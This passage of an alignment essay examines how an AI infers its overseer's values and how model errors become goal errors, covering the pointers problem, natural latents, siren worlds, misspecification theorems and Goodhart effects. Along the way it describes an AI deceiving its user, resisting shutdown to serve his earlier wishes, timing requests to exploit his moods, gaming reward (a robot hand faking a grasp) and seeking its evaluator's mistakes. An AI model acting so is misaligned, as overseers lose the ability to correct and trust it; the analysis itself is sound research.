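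If people have this knowledge, engineers might be able to give it to an AI. They commonly try to do this by assuming that people are *noisily rational*, meaning they make mistakes at random and make serious ones less often. This assumption rules out the perverse Hugh, but it leads an AI to misread anyone who makes the same mistake repeatedly. If Hugh always keeps the first photograph in a folder because he can't be bothered to scroll down, Arthur will conclude that Hugh prefers whichever photograph comes first.

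Arthur could instead learn Hugh's biases and goals together. Filan (2020) interviewed the researcher Rohin Shah about an attempt to do this and why it is hard. Armstrong and Mindermann call one such method a promising first try. It starts by assuming noisy rationality, then adjusts the planner to fit a person who makes systematic errors. Noisy rationality serves as the normative assumption, so the method should work best for people whose behaviour isn't too far from it.

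Looking inside the person might also help show what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who calls with a strong hand. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to lose to her opponent, Bob, to flatter him, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the one hand that beats hers. She reaches the same decision by different reasoning in each case, so someone who could read the algorithm in her head could tell which it was. They would still need to know what each part of the algorithm stood for. Engineers have the same difficulty when they search an AI for a concept.

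The most practical source is probably what people write about one another. An AI trained on human text has read a vast number of explanations of why somebody did something, and very few of them describe a person who spends a lifetime bringing about the opposite of what he wants. Engineers who use these explanations have to assume that people are mostly right about each other, which is itself a normative assumption, though a fairly modest one. The explanations also include people's disagreements. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

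So more observations of Hugh's choices might be enough, but only if Arthur also made the right assumptions. Even then, some of Hugh's wishes wouldn't show in his choices. John Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) gives the example of people whose lives Hugh's choices will never noticeably affect. Hugh wants them to be happy, but none of his choices could show it. Arthur would have to ask him and assume that he answered sincerely.

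An approval-directed agent can partly avoid this difficulty. It only needs to predict the rating Hugh would give, and Armstrong and Mindermann's result doesn't rule out predicting everything he does perfectly. The agent never has to decide which of his ratings are mistakes, but this also means it can't correct the mistaken ones.

### Concepts without a counterpart

Suppose an AI has the right assumptions and has worked out what its overseer wants. Those wants are still expressed in terms of the overseer's own picture of the world, which the AI may not share.

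Wentworth's argument begins with *latent variables*, which a model infers instead of observing directly. Hugh's eyes receive patterns of light, and from these he infers trees, cars and other people's moods. Nearly everything he cares about is also inferred. He wants his sister to be happy, and her smile is only evidence that she is. Wentworth concludes that human values are a function of the latent variables in people's own world-models. An AI that serves those values has to find out what, if anything, the variables correspond to in the world or in its own world-model. Wentworth calls the problem of finding this correspondence the *pointers problem*.

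Demski's *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021) uses depression as an example. People talk about depression as a single underlying condition that causes symptoms. Many psychologists think there is no such condition, only symptoms that reinforce one another, as when poor sleep leads to low mood and low mood to worse sleep. In the example, people can never grasp this second picture, and Arthur's world-model contains all the interacting symptoms but nothing that corresponds to "depression". Hugh asks Arthur to cure his depression. Arthur could deceive him into believing it is gone. Arthur could also adopt Hugh's cruder picture, but would then give up the knowledge that makes it useful.

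Wentworth's example is a person who wants ghosts to be happy. If there are no ghosts, it's unclear what an AI should do for him. One answer is that it should do nothing, since no ghost is suffering. Demski makes the case harder by supposing that a man bases his whole morality on what his ancestors' ghosts would want, including why he is honest and why he doesn't murder his relatives. When he learns that there are no ghosts, he might keep the same values without the explanation. He might drop every value he justified by ghosts and keep only pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or he might try to work out what he would have valued if he had never believed in ghosts. Arthur might be able to predict which of these he would do, but the man doesn't trust his first reaction and would want help thinking it through.

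A reader objected that this describes a very unusual mind, since most people who believe in ghosts also care about their families directly and would go on protecting them. That is probably true of ghosts, but it is less comforting if an AI's picture of the world turns out to have no place for concepts such as "person" or "choice", which far more of our values depend on.

Vanessa Kosoy, whose PreDCA proposal also has to infer a user's goals, suggested in a review of Wentworth's post that the user is still learning and so doesn't have one fixed picture of the world. In Kosoy's model, the user has a loose basic picture, and his utility function *r* scores the states in it. Every more detailed theory he might come to believe includes a map *ι* from its states to those of the basic picture, so a state *s* of the detailed theory gets the score *r*(*ι*(*s*)). This explains how someone can value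 things sensibly before knowing what the world is like. It works for theories that fit the basic picture, and Kosoy leaves open what happens when two theories predict the same observations but differ in what they imply about the things the user values.

### Translating concepts or trusting better models

Wentworth's answer is to look for concepts that are certain to translate. Take a loaded die that someone rolls 1,000 times. Hugh explains the results by the die's bias. Arthur might use quite different variables, perhaps a detailed model of how the die tumbles. If we split the rolls into two halves, the bias has two useful properties, at least approximately:

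- **Mediation.** For someone who knows the bias, the first 500 rolls give no further help in predicting the second 500.
- **Redundancy.** Either half is enough to work out the bias.

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, call a variable with both properties a *natural latent*. They prove that if Hugh's concept is a natural latent, any variables Arthur uses will determine it, provided that he and Hugh make the same predictions about the two halves and that Arthur's variables fully account for the connection between them. Arthur's variables must then capture everything the halves have in common, including the bias.

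Without further restrictions on Arthur's model, Arthur's variable might be the full record of just the first half, or just the second. So a concept is guaranteed to translate only if it can be recovered from either half alone, which is the redundancy condition.

The theorem also holds approximately. In one worked example, someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then does the same again. The two batches nearly always agree, and Wentworth and Lorell calculate that the coin's bias settles the answer to within about 0.12 bits. (A fair coin toss has an uncertainty of 1 bit.)

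Concepts also seem to converge in practice. Babies learn a word from a few examples, so they must have picked out most of the likely meanings before hearing it. Different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations, many of which people can interpret.

Natural latents don't always exist, and depression may not be one. If poor sleep directly causes low mood, the two symptoms are still correlated even when we know that someone is depressed, so mediation fails for that pair. A good translation might still exist, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

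The theory is also unfinished. *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth's yearly account of his research, describes natural latents as a foothold. They show what information a good summary of a physical system must contain, but much less about how a mind would represent it. *The Plan* also describes the question of how networks represent the structure of their environment as "wide open". A reader replied that concepts like love and humour may depend on having a human kind of mind, which would make them natural for people but not for an AI. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) argues that the theory has too few worked examples and that these are too loosely connected to the mathematics. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth sets out a much more pessimistic view, in which an AI's concepts are alien to ours and become more so as it grows more powerful.

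Demski thinks translation is close to the right idea but flawed, because an AI looking for the best available translation will use it even when all the translations are bad. He suggests that the AI pursue people's values using models that, by those people's own standards, track what they care about. Suppose Hugh meets a psychiatrist who is also trained in philosophy and has won a Nobel Prize for a theory of depression that led to better treatments. Hugh may not understand the theory, but he may well trust her judgment of how depressed he is more than his own. He could similarly come to believe that Arthur's estimate of his depression is more accurate than his own.

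Hugh, the overseer, needs to expect the estimate made by Arthur, the AI, to match the truth. If Arthur instead aimed to match Hugh's opinion, it could succeed by changing that opinion. Wentworth agreed that some version of Demski's approach seems unavoidable.

Arthur can use both answers, translating concepts like temperature and relying on Hugh's trust for concepts like depression. Demski's answer covers more cases, but it depends on Hugh being good at recognising a trustworthy model, and people sometimes trust impressive experts who are wrong. More data about Hugh would help Arthur learn what he means by "depression" and whose judgment he would accept. Arthur still wouldn't know what to do for someone whose central concept refers to nothing, because that person hasn't decided it himself.

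### Blind spots in an accurate model

Suppose instead that Arthur can predict every judgment Hugh would make. Wentworth describes an AI that tries to learn a person's values by showing him pictures from possible worlds and asking him to rank the worlds. Two of the worlds are the same except that in one, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. The pictures look alike, so he ranks the two worlds about equally, although he would much prefer the one without the genocide. In a few other worlds, the pictures include news reports of mass graves, and he ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that he wants mass killings kept out of the news.

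The AI's predictions here are accurate. Like the human simulator, it predicts people best by copying their mistakes too. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* discusses an argument that such an AI will give high scores to the cases that people rate too highly.

More of the same data therefore makes the model copy Hugh's blind spots more accurately. Different data could help, such as his rankings after someone has told him about the genocide. But someone has to know that the genocide matters to Hugh before thinking to mention it, and the AI was trying to learn what matters to him.

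The problem remains when Hugh judges the AI's actions instead of pictures, because he can't foresee all the effects of a complicated action and may not understand it at all, as with the plasma resonances.

Human judgment is also a poorer guide to large questions than to small ones. Hugh cares about the happiness of a stranger in Mumbai, but he never has to think about her, because his choices don't affect her in ways he can predict. Wentworth observes that people rarely, if ever, evaluate how good the whole world is, and instead only compare options. If the value of the world is a sum *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + …, and a choice changes only *x*₃, then Hugh only needs to compare *f*₃(*x*₃) under each option. A powerful AI's choices could change thousands of terms at once. Hugh has never made a choice like that, so the model has no experienced judgment of his to copy.

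The danger grows when an AI searches widely for the future that Hugh would rate highest. Stuart Armstrong introduced the idea of a *siren world*, a possible future that seems wonderful to anyone who inspects it but is terrible in ways the inspection misses. Demski uses the idea to argue that even a perfect model of human judgment isn't enough for choosing futures. A future is too big for anyone to inspect completely, so there could be misery in the parts that an inspection leaves out.

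A large enough search will come across a siren world even if nobody builds one on purpose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one possible future in a thousand is good and one in a billion is a siren world. If Arthur considers 10,000 futures, about ten are good, and there is only about a 1 in 100,000 chance that any is a siren world. If it considers a trillion, about a billion are good and about a thousand are siren worlds. Arthur picks the future that looks best, and a siren world can look better than the good ones because everything in it can serve the inspection, while a good world also has to be good for the people who live in it.

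This doesn't prove that the top-rated future would be a siren world. Hiding misery takes effort, and the easiest way for a future to look good may often be to be good. That is a fair reason to expect most highly rated futures to be fine, but a weaker reason to trust the single highest-rated one in a trillion, where an unusual flaw in Hugh's judgment would have the most effect.

Demski mentions Armstrong's hypothesis that every terrible future has a flaw somebody could describe, and that people would reject the future once they heard the description. This would make the problem easier. If it is true, Arthur could show the modelled Hugh each plan and the strongest objections to it. One participant in the discussion of Demski's post was pessimistic, because people might notice important flaws only after very long reflection and have no quick way to demonstrate them to others. The proposals for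 an idealised Hugh give the modelled person more time and help, which is another way to try to reduce his blind spots.

### Which Hugh to model

So far Hugh has had one set of judgments, but a real person's judgments vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of the questions changed the values people reported. In another study, psychologists asked people which choice in a gambling puzzle was rational, then argued for one of the answers. Some people changed their minds.

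Suppose Hugh would rate deleting his near-duplicates 8 out of 10 on an ordinary Sunday, but 2 out of 10 in the week after his mother's funeral. A model that ignores his circumstances might predict 5, which is wrong on both occasions. With more data, Arthur could learn to predict both ratings correctly, but accurate predictions would not determine which rating it should act on.

Arthur could also exploit this variation. If it knows that on Sundays Hugh approves deletions, it can wait until Sunday to ask. By choosing when to ask, it could get his approval without lying to him or changing his mind.

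Hugh's opinions about his own moods help somewhat. He may have told his sister never to let him throw anything away while he is upset. In the discussion of Demski's post, a reader suggests that we shouldn't think of human values as one precise target, since people are inconsistent, have views about their inconsistency, and don't entirely trust those views either. Armstrong and Mindermann similarly argue against relying on a person's own account of when he is being rational, which also depends on his history and on how he is asked. Hugh's rule about throwing things away is still better guidance than an average of 8 and 2, because he made it with both states in mind.

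Hugh also changes over longer periods, and more data about the past can't determine whether Arthur should serve the man he was or the man he is becoming. One choice Demski considers is for the AI always to serve the person as he is now, or was a moment ago. Arthur then gains nothing by manipulating Hugh, just as when it judges plans by today's Hugh. But Arthur's goal shifts whenever Hugh's does, so it may later undo its own work. Demski accepts this because nobody can be fully aligned with a person whose goals at different times conflict.

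The other choice is to serve Hugh as he was when he switched Arthur on. Arthur's goal is then stable, but if Hugh's wishes later change, Arthur may manipulate him or stop him from shutting it down in order to serve the earlier Hugh. Demski adds that a system working correctly would do this only if the earlier Hugh would have endorsed it. Some people would endorse it in case they became addicted to a drug or joined a cult, but few would in case they changed their mind about photographs.

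## How errors in the model become errors in the goal

A difference between Hugh and Arthur's model of him matters when it changes what Arthur does. Arthur can make an error when it uses Hugh's behaviour to infer what he wants, and the error can grow when Arthur searches for the plan that best serves the goal it inferred.

### Getting the sign wrong

Suppose Hugh's archive software lets him store each photograph in format A or format B, and he picks A 73% of the time. To infer how much better A is for him, Arthur uses the *logistic choice model*, a standard mathematical form of the assumption that people are noisily rational. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the values of the two formats to Hugh, the chance that he picks A is

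P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))).

*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) explains how engineers use this model to learn a reward function from people's choices between short samples of an AI's behaviour. A rate of 73% corresponds to a difference of ln(0.73/0.27), or about 1.0, so Arthur concludes that Hugh prefers A.

But the software had already ticked A, and people tend to leave defaults alone. If being the default adds 1.5 to an option's pull, then *r*(A) − *r*(B) + 1.5 is about 1.0, so the true difference, *r*(A) − *r*(B), is about −0.5 and Hugh prefers B. With neither box ticked, he would pick A only 38% of the time.

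This is an example of *misspecification*, a mismatch between the assumptions built into a model of a person and how the person thinks or behaves. Arthur's model fits the data perfectly, and another million choices of the same kind would only make Arthur surer of the wrong answer. Different data would help, because if the software ticked B instead, Hugh would pick A just 12% of the time, and Arthur's model couldn't explain the change. But someone has to think of changing the default. Hugh might also object when he sees what Arthur is doing, which helps unless Arthur misunderstands his objections too.

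Other errors of this kind are harmless. If Hugh chooses twice as consistently as Arthur assumes, every true difference is half what Arthur infers. Halving all the differences doesn't change the ranking of plans, so Arthur still picks the right plan. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) note that the standard models tolerate any error about how noisy a person's choices are.

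A more damaging mistake is to assume Hugh wants something for its own sake when he wants it as a means to something else. Van Roy's example comes from an experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player must climb a ladder to reach a key. People compared short clips of play, and the AI learned a reward function from their choices. It then climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. People like a clip that ends near the key because the player can go on to get it, but the learned reward function rewarded the position itself.

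Van Roy also presents a theorem showing that even a slight confusion of this kind can lead to the worst possible behaviour. Suppose Arthur waits about 100 days for a box of old photographs, loses 1 point for spending a day unpacking it, and gains 20 points the next day for a finished album. That is 19 points every 102 days, or about 0.19 a day. But suppose Arthur has learned to score a day of unpacking at +1, because Hugh was always pleased to see it. By that scoring, finishing albums yields about 0.21 a day, while unpacking and repacking the same box forever yields 1 a day. Arthur therefore keeps repacking the box, and his true score is −1 a day, the worst possible in this example.

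The theorem concerns very valuable goals that the agent can rarely reach, so it doesn't show that every such confusion is disastrous. Van Roy and a colleague have proposed a choice model that scores a clip by the rewards in it plus the value of the position where it ends. This lets the learning method attribute some of people's choices to what they expect to happen later.

### Whether small errors stay small

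No model of a person will be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly accurate model leads to a nearly accurate goal. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) studies this question for inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring a reward function from behaviour.

They prove that in the worst case, a small error in the model produces a large error in the inferred goal, at least when people choose from a continuous range of actions. For any model, any set of recorded actions and any limit on the model's error, however small, there is a possible person for whom the model's error stays within that limit in every situation and each recorded action was the most likely one. The distance between this person's real goal and the inferred goal is more than 70% of the greatest distance between any two possible goals.

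The proof constructs a person who departs from the observer's model only near the choices the observer has seen. Suppose Arthur has seen Hugh set a brightness slider once, at 0.62. The proof's Hugh behaves as Arthur's model predicts except in a tiny interval around 0.62. If he has one particular taste, he is enormously more likely to stop there than the model predicts. The interval is too narrow to affect the model's overall accuracy, but it contains Arthur's only observation. Hong and colleagues think such a coincidence is unlikely in practice, which is reasonable as long as nobody chooses the observations to mislead Arthur.

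Their second result is more hopeful. Let *θ*\* be the numbers that describe the person's real goal and *θ̃* the numbers Arthur infers. Under certain conditions, the expected squared error satisfies

E‖*θ̃* − *θ*\*‖² ≤ (2/*c*) × *D*,

where *D* measures how far the model's predictions are from the person's real behaviour, averaged over the situations the person actually gets into. The constant *c* is larger when the evidence distinguishes more sharply between goals. A better model therefore comes with a better guarantee, though slowly. Because the bound is on the squared error, halving *D* reduces the guaranteed maximum distance by only about 30%.

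One condition is that a single goal fits the data best. Another, *strong log-concavity*, roughly requires that making an option more valuable never turns someone away from it. For example, if Hugh prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate better shouldn't make him switch to vanilla. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem in which this condition fails, but they expect it to hold for many ordinary biases.

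Experiments by Hong and colleagues agree with the hopeful result. In small grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction or cared too much about immediate rewards. In a spacecraft-landing game, the task was to infer where the pilot was trying to land. Flights came from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers then trained a program to imitate these flights and gradually moved their model of the pilot from near-perfect flying towards the imitation. As the model improved, so did the estimate of the intended landing site, and no small error in the model caused a large error in the estimate.

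This is good evidence that natural mistakes don't usually behave like the worst case. But in each experiment the unknown goal was a single number, such as the position of the landing pad. What Hugh wants from Arthur has many more dimensions, and an error in any of them could go unnoticed.

Skalse and Abate are much more pessimistic. They measure the distance between two goals by how differently the goals rank possible ways of behaving, so the distance is zero only if the rankings are identical. They prove that in any model where behaviour changes smoothly with the goal, a small error in the observed behaviour doesn't guarantee a small error in the goal by this measure. One reason is that Hugh may be nearly indifferent between two options. If *r*(A) − *r*(B) is 0.01, he picks A 50.25% of the time, and if it is −0.01, he picks A 49.75% of the time. His behaviour is almost the same in both cases,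 but the two goals rank A and B in opposite orders.

They also prove that arbitrarily small errors about how much a person discounts the future can cause large errors in the goal. Suppose Arthur assumes that Hugh values a point tomorrow at 0.90 of a point today. An arrangement that takes 90 points from Hugh today and gives him 100 tomorrow is then worth −90 + 0.90 × 100 = 0, so including it in Hugh's goal would not change Arthur's predictions. Arthur could include a thousand such arrangements and fit Hugh's behaviour equally well. But if Hugh's real figure is 0.91, each is worth 1 point, and together they could outweigh everything he really cares about. A similar result holds for small errors about how actions lead to outcomes.

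The disagreement comes mostly from different assumptions. Hong and colleagues assume that the data single out one goal. Skalse and Abate reply that this is false in most real cases, and it certainly fails for values that no behaviour could identify. They also point out that two goals can be numerically close even when they rank everything in opposite orders. Their own results, however, allow Arthur to consider every possible reward function, including one with a thousand cancelling arrangements. They suggest that ruling out such functions might help, as long as this doesn't also rule out the person's real goal.

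So the hopeful guarantee depends on knowing something about Hugh's goal before watching him, which is probably realistic for landing a spacecraft and less so for running his affairs. Skalse and Abate's longer article, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), cites one study which found that errors about which options a person was choosing among can be catastrophic. It cites another which confirmed that inaccurate models of people can lead to large errors in the inferred goal, but found that these errors shrink as the models improve.

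### When better predictions give worse inferences

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) shows that it can be misleading to judge an overseer-model by how well it predicts what the overseer does. The paper compares people who simply do what they want with people who choose their actions to teach a robot.

In one example, a robot has to work out whether people may walk on the grass. It considers both answers equally likely, then sees someone take the pavement. If the grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching still uses the pavement about half the time, so a robot that assumes it is watching such a person lowers its estimate of the chance that grass is allowed from 1/2 to 1/3. A teacher would have walked on the grass if it were allowed, so a robot that assumes it is watching a teacher concludes that grass is forbidden. If the person wasn't teaching, that robot is certain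 of something it has little evidence for. The opposite mistake is milder, because a robot that mistakes a teacher for someone who isn't teaching only learns less than it could.

Milli and Dragan prove that this holds for any task in which the person and the robot share the same payoff. The proof has three parts:

- A literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who isn't teaching, because the teacher has adapted to it.
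- With someone who isn't teaching, a literal robot does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching, because the literal robot's assumption is correct.
- It follows that a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a robot that expects teaching with someone who isn't teaching.

They then tested both robots on data that other researchers had collected from 60 people. Each person moved through grids of coloured tiles, and the robots had to infer which colours were safe. Some people knew that a learner would see their route and that they would share in the learner's winnings. Even with these people, the literal robot was at least as accurate as the robot that expected teaching, although the small difference could be due to chance. This was surprising because the teaching model predicted these people's behaviour better than the literal model did.

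Part of the explanation is that only 70% of the would-be teachers fitted the teaching model better. But in simulations with that mixture, the robot that expected teaching was still 90% accurate and did better than the literal robot, so the real people must also have differed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

Milli and Dragan give a small example of how the better predictor can make worse inferences. In a version about photographs, Arthur has records of nine occasions on which it later learned what Hugh wanted. Hugh wanted to keep a photograph on three occasions, and he said "keep" twice and "not sure" once. He wanted to delete it on the other six, and he said "delete" four times and "not sure" twice.

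One model of Hugh matches these frequencies exactly. Another has him saying "not sure" two-thirds of the time when he wants to delete, twice the real rate. The accurate model makes the recorded answers four times as probable. But if Arthur starts by assuming that Hugh is equally likely to want either thing, then when Hugh says "not sure", the accurate model leaves the odds even, while the inaccurate one gives a 2/3 chance that he wants to delete. Hugh did want to delete on two of the three occasions when he said "not sure", so the inaccurate model gives better inferences.

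The accurate model does worse here only because Arthur's starting assumption is wrong. Hugh wanted to delete twice as often as he wanted to keep, and the bad model's error happens to compensate for Arthur's mistaken odds. If Arthur started with the right odds, the accurate model would do just as well. The example shows that improving one part of an overseer-model can make Arthur's conclusions worse if another part is still wrong, but it isn't a reason to prefer inaccurate models.

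### Modelling what Hugh believes he is rating

Some misspecification comes from what Hugh thinks happened. In an early experiment, people rated videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball but looked as if it was holding it, so people rated the behaviour highly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what the evaluator believed. If the AI knows that the person thought the hand was holding the ball, it can learn that the person likes grasping rather than hands in front of balls.

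They describe an outcome by its *features*, which are the things the evaluator cares about. Its real value is the sum, over all features, of how much of each is present times how much the person values it. The person's rating is the same sum with the amounts the person *believes* are present. Here is how this works for two of Arthur's clean-ups, with invented numbers:

| | Space freed | Photographs lost | Losses Hugh notices | Hugh's rating |
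|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First clean-up** | 10 GB | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| **Second clean-up** | 10 GB | 2 | 2 | −10 |

If Arthur assumes that Hugh noticed everything, the only values that fit both ratings are about +6.7 for each lost photograph and −2.3 for each gigabyte freed. Arthur would conclude that Hugh enjoys losing photographs and dislikes free space. If Arthur instead uses what Hugh believed, the rating of the first clean-up depends only on space, so each gigabyte freed is worth 1 point. The second rating then implies that each lost photograph is worth −10. The first clean-up, which Hugh rated 10, was therefore worth 10 − 50 = −40.

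This wouldn't work if Hugh never noticed a loss, because his ratings would then be compatible with any value for lost photographs. Lang and Forré use the term *ambiguity* for the differences that remain between the goals that fit the feedback. In one of their examples, an evaluator of computer code overlooks every security flaw, so an AI could infer a goal that rewards such flaws. Adding one piece of code in which the evaluator notices a flaw removes the ambiguity. A belief model is *complete* if no ambiguity remains, which happens when the evaluator's beliefs about the examples vary enough to separate all the features that matter.

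Background knowledge can replace some examples. For example, if a child called Alice cares about four features of a story, her ratings of four suitable stories are enough to work out how much she likes each feature. If we already know that children like scary stories exactly as much as they dislike moral lessons, three ratings are enough.

This assumes that Arthur knows exactly which features Hugh cares about and what Hugh believes. Lang and Forré relax this assumption with a condition called *covering*. Arthur's belief model covers the true one if, for every goal that the true model allows, Arthur's model contains a goal that gives the same real values and the same ratings. Arthur's model may use different features, and more of them. If it covers the true model and is complete, the goal inferred from Hugh's ratings is the right one.

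For example, suppose an evaluator sees a robot hand and a button from one side and doesn't care which way round the scene is. Arthur's model may treat every orientation as a separate situation. It still covers the evaluator's model, but the ratings are consistent with several goals unless Arthur's model also assumes that mirrored and rotated scenes deserve the same reward.

A richer model is more likely to cover the true one, but it has at least as much ambiguity, so it may need more feedback or background knowledge. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from large general-purpose AI systems, whose internal features may translate into human concepts by linear formulas. The proposal is preliminary, and they haven't yet tested it in practice.

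The approach addresses the problem directly by giving Arthur a way to learn from wrong ratings. However, covering allows for unnecessary detail in the belief model but not for false beliefs about Hugh. If Arthur wrongly thinks Hugh noticed the five lost photographs, he again concludes that Hugh didn't mind the loss. The theory also assumes that values add up feature by feature and that Arthur knows the ratings exactly.

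### What a search does to errors

Once Arthur has a goal, it looks for a plan that scores well. Suppose the true values of possible plans are normally distributed with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Arthur's model adds an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 0.5²), or about 1.12.

If Arthur considers 1,000 plans, the highest score is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which is a score of about 3.6. True value accounts for 1/1.25, or 80%, of the variance in the scores, so the plan with the highest score is worth about 0.8 × 3.6 = 2.9. Arthur overestimates this plan because the highest-scoring plan usually has an error that raises its score. But the plan with the highest true value is worth only about 3.2, so Hugh loses only about 0.3 from Arthur's error.

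The result is very different if a few errors are huge. Suppose the model also overrates one plan in 1,000 by more than 10 points, one in 4,000 by more than 20, one in 16,000 by more than 40, and so on, regardless of how good the plans are.

| Plans considered | True value of the chosen plan, normal errors only | True value with rare huge errors as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 100 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
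| 1,000 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.4 | Less than 0.1 |

A longer search always helps when the errors are normal, but when there are rare huge errors, it helps only until it is long enough to find one, and then nearly all the benefit disappears. Demski and Garrabrant warn about this kind of sudden failure, since searches of 100 plans would give little sign of what happens at 10,000.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if extreme values become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution. A very high score can come from a very good plan or a very large error, and if only the errors are heavy-tailed, a large error is by far the more likely cause. So as the required score rises, the expected value of the plans that reach it falls back to that of a plan picked at random. The proof assumes that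 errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail. If the errors have very light tails and there is no limit to how good a plan can be, the expected value rises without limit.

Kwa and colleagues mainly study a common precaution in training language models. Engineers reward a model for text that is predicted to please people, and as a precaution they penalise it for departing from its earlier behaviour. Kwa and colleagues prove that this penalty isn't enough when the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed. A model can behave almost exactly as before but occasionally produce something that mistakenly gets an enormous score. Its average score can then be as high as you like while the model is no more useful than before.

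Kwa and colleagues examined two programs that predict people's ratings and found that the scores looked light-tailed, which suggests that the errors are too. Optimising hard for such scores can still make the results worse, and they think this is because errors and true value aren't independent. They describe a case in which the errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, but only middling plans have any error. A very high score then nearly always belongs to an overrated middling plan, so a long search does little good.

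A model whose errors are small everywhere is much safer. If the predicted rating *m*(*a*) is never more than *e* away from the true rating *r*(*a*), the chosen plan is at most 2*e* worse than the best one, however many plans Arthur considers. One participant in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* argues that an approximate model is fine if it is approximately right everywhere. The other replies that at the age of 20 they decided to maximise the number of pages they read per day, and ended up reading easier books. But counting pages isn't approximately right everywhere, because it works well for comparing days spent on similar books but badly for comparing a thriller with a textbook.

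The harm also depends on whether Arthur uses the model as evidence or as the standard. If the model is evidence, Arthur can allow for its errors. Suppose a familiar plan scores 3 with a typical error of 0.5, and a strange plan scores 4 with a typical error of 2. Arthur should expect the familiar plan to be worth 3 × 1/(1 + 0.25) = 2.4 and the strange one only 4 × 1/(1 + 4) = 0.8, so it picks the familiar plan. If the model is the standard, Arthur picks the plan that scores 4. Allowing for errors works only if Arthur knows where its model is unreliable, which is hard if the errors come from an assumption nobody has questioned.

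### Planners that look for mistakes

In these examples Arthur finds errors by accident. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that an agent whose aim is a high rating from an evaluator will look for them on purpose, and that this applies to approval-directed agents. He compares an AI that values diamonds with an AI that values a high output from the part of itself that judges how many diamonds a plan would produce. Training rewarded the second AI whenever that output was high, so it has learned a lot about the judging part and would readily consider a plan like "study how the judging part works". The first AI would seldom think of this. Similarly, an animal-welfare activist and a businessman think of different plans, as well as grading plans differently.

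Rohin Shah replied that both AIs choose plans using a model that can be wrong. If the judging part evaluates the whole plan, and gives a low rating to any plan it detects would fool it, the second AI might do fine. Their disagreement is then about how often the judging part would fail to detect such a plan. Shah also asked how training would give an AI the right values. For example, a child brought up to value hard work might come to value difficult challenges instead, take increasingly hard courses, and get worse grades.

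Shah is right that every planner has to judge plans somehow, but Turner's point about where plans come from is important because it weakens one of the main remedies, optimising less. Instead of taking the highest-scoring plan, Arthur could pick at random from all the plans that score at least 2. Kwa and colleagues mention that selecting by a threshold could represent such an agent. With the rare huge errors in the table, only about 3% of passing plans would be badly overrated, and the average passing plan would be worth about 1.9. This is better than the 1.1 Arthur gets by taking the best of 1,000, and it doesn't get worse as Arthur considers more plans.

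The threshold has to be modest, however, because if Arthur required a score of 6, practically every plan that passed would have a huge error. The method also assumes that bad plans are rare among those Arthur thinks of, so it does little good if Arthur has learned to think of plans that exploit the evaluator. If one plan in 10 has a huge error instead of one in 1,000, about 75% of the plans that score at least 2 are badly overrated, and the average plan that passes is worth only about 0.5.

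Another remedy is an evaluator that gives low ratings to searching for its mistakes, as in Christiano's suggestion that an approval-directed agent's internal steps should also need approval. Turner answers that in the agent he has in mind, the evaluator doesn't influence what the planner thinks about. This fairly describes an agent that rates only finished plans, but not one that uses predicted approval to decide whether to continue a line of thought.

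Even then, the evaluator has to recognise what kind of search it is. Hugh might be glad to have Arthur look for flaws in its model of him, but that search could produce the same list as a search for plans that he would mistakenly love.

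## What language models show about predicted people and predicted approval

Many of the arguments about overseer-models rely on imaginary cases like Hugh's archive. Language models, which learn to predict text from huge amounts of human writing, let researchers measure how well a machine predicts a particular person's opinions on many subjects. But how accurately a system predicts people doesn't determine how it behaves. Arthur could predict Hugh's opinion of a plan perfectly and ignore it, or could try hard to please Hugh while badly misunderstanding him.

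### Simulating people from interviews

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) simulated 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each person about their life and their views on current issues. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes, filled in a personality questionnaire and played five economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated the survey, questionnaire and games.

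For each simulation, the researchers gave a language model some information about one person, told it to imitate that person, and asked it questions whose answers it hadn't seen. The study dates from 2024, but its latest version uses Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model from 2026. These are its results on 150 survey questions:

| Source of the predicted answer | Matches the person's real answer |
|---|---|
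| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
| A simulation given demographic facts | 60.4% |
| A simulation given a paragraph the person wrote about themselves | 59.7% |
| A simulation given the interview | 69.4% |
| A simulation given survey answers | 69.3% |
| A simulation given both | 72.8% |
| A smaller model given both and trained on other people's answers to the same questions | 75.2% |
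| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% |

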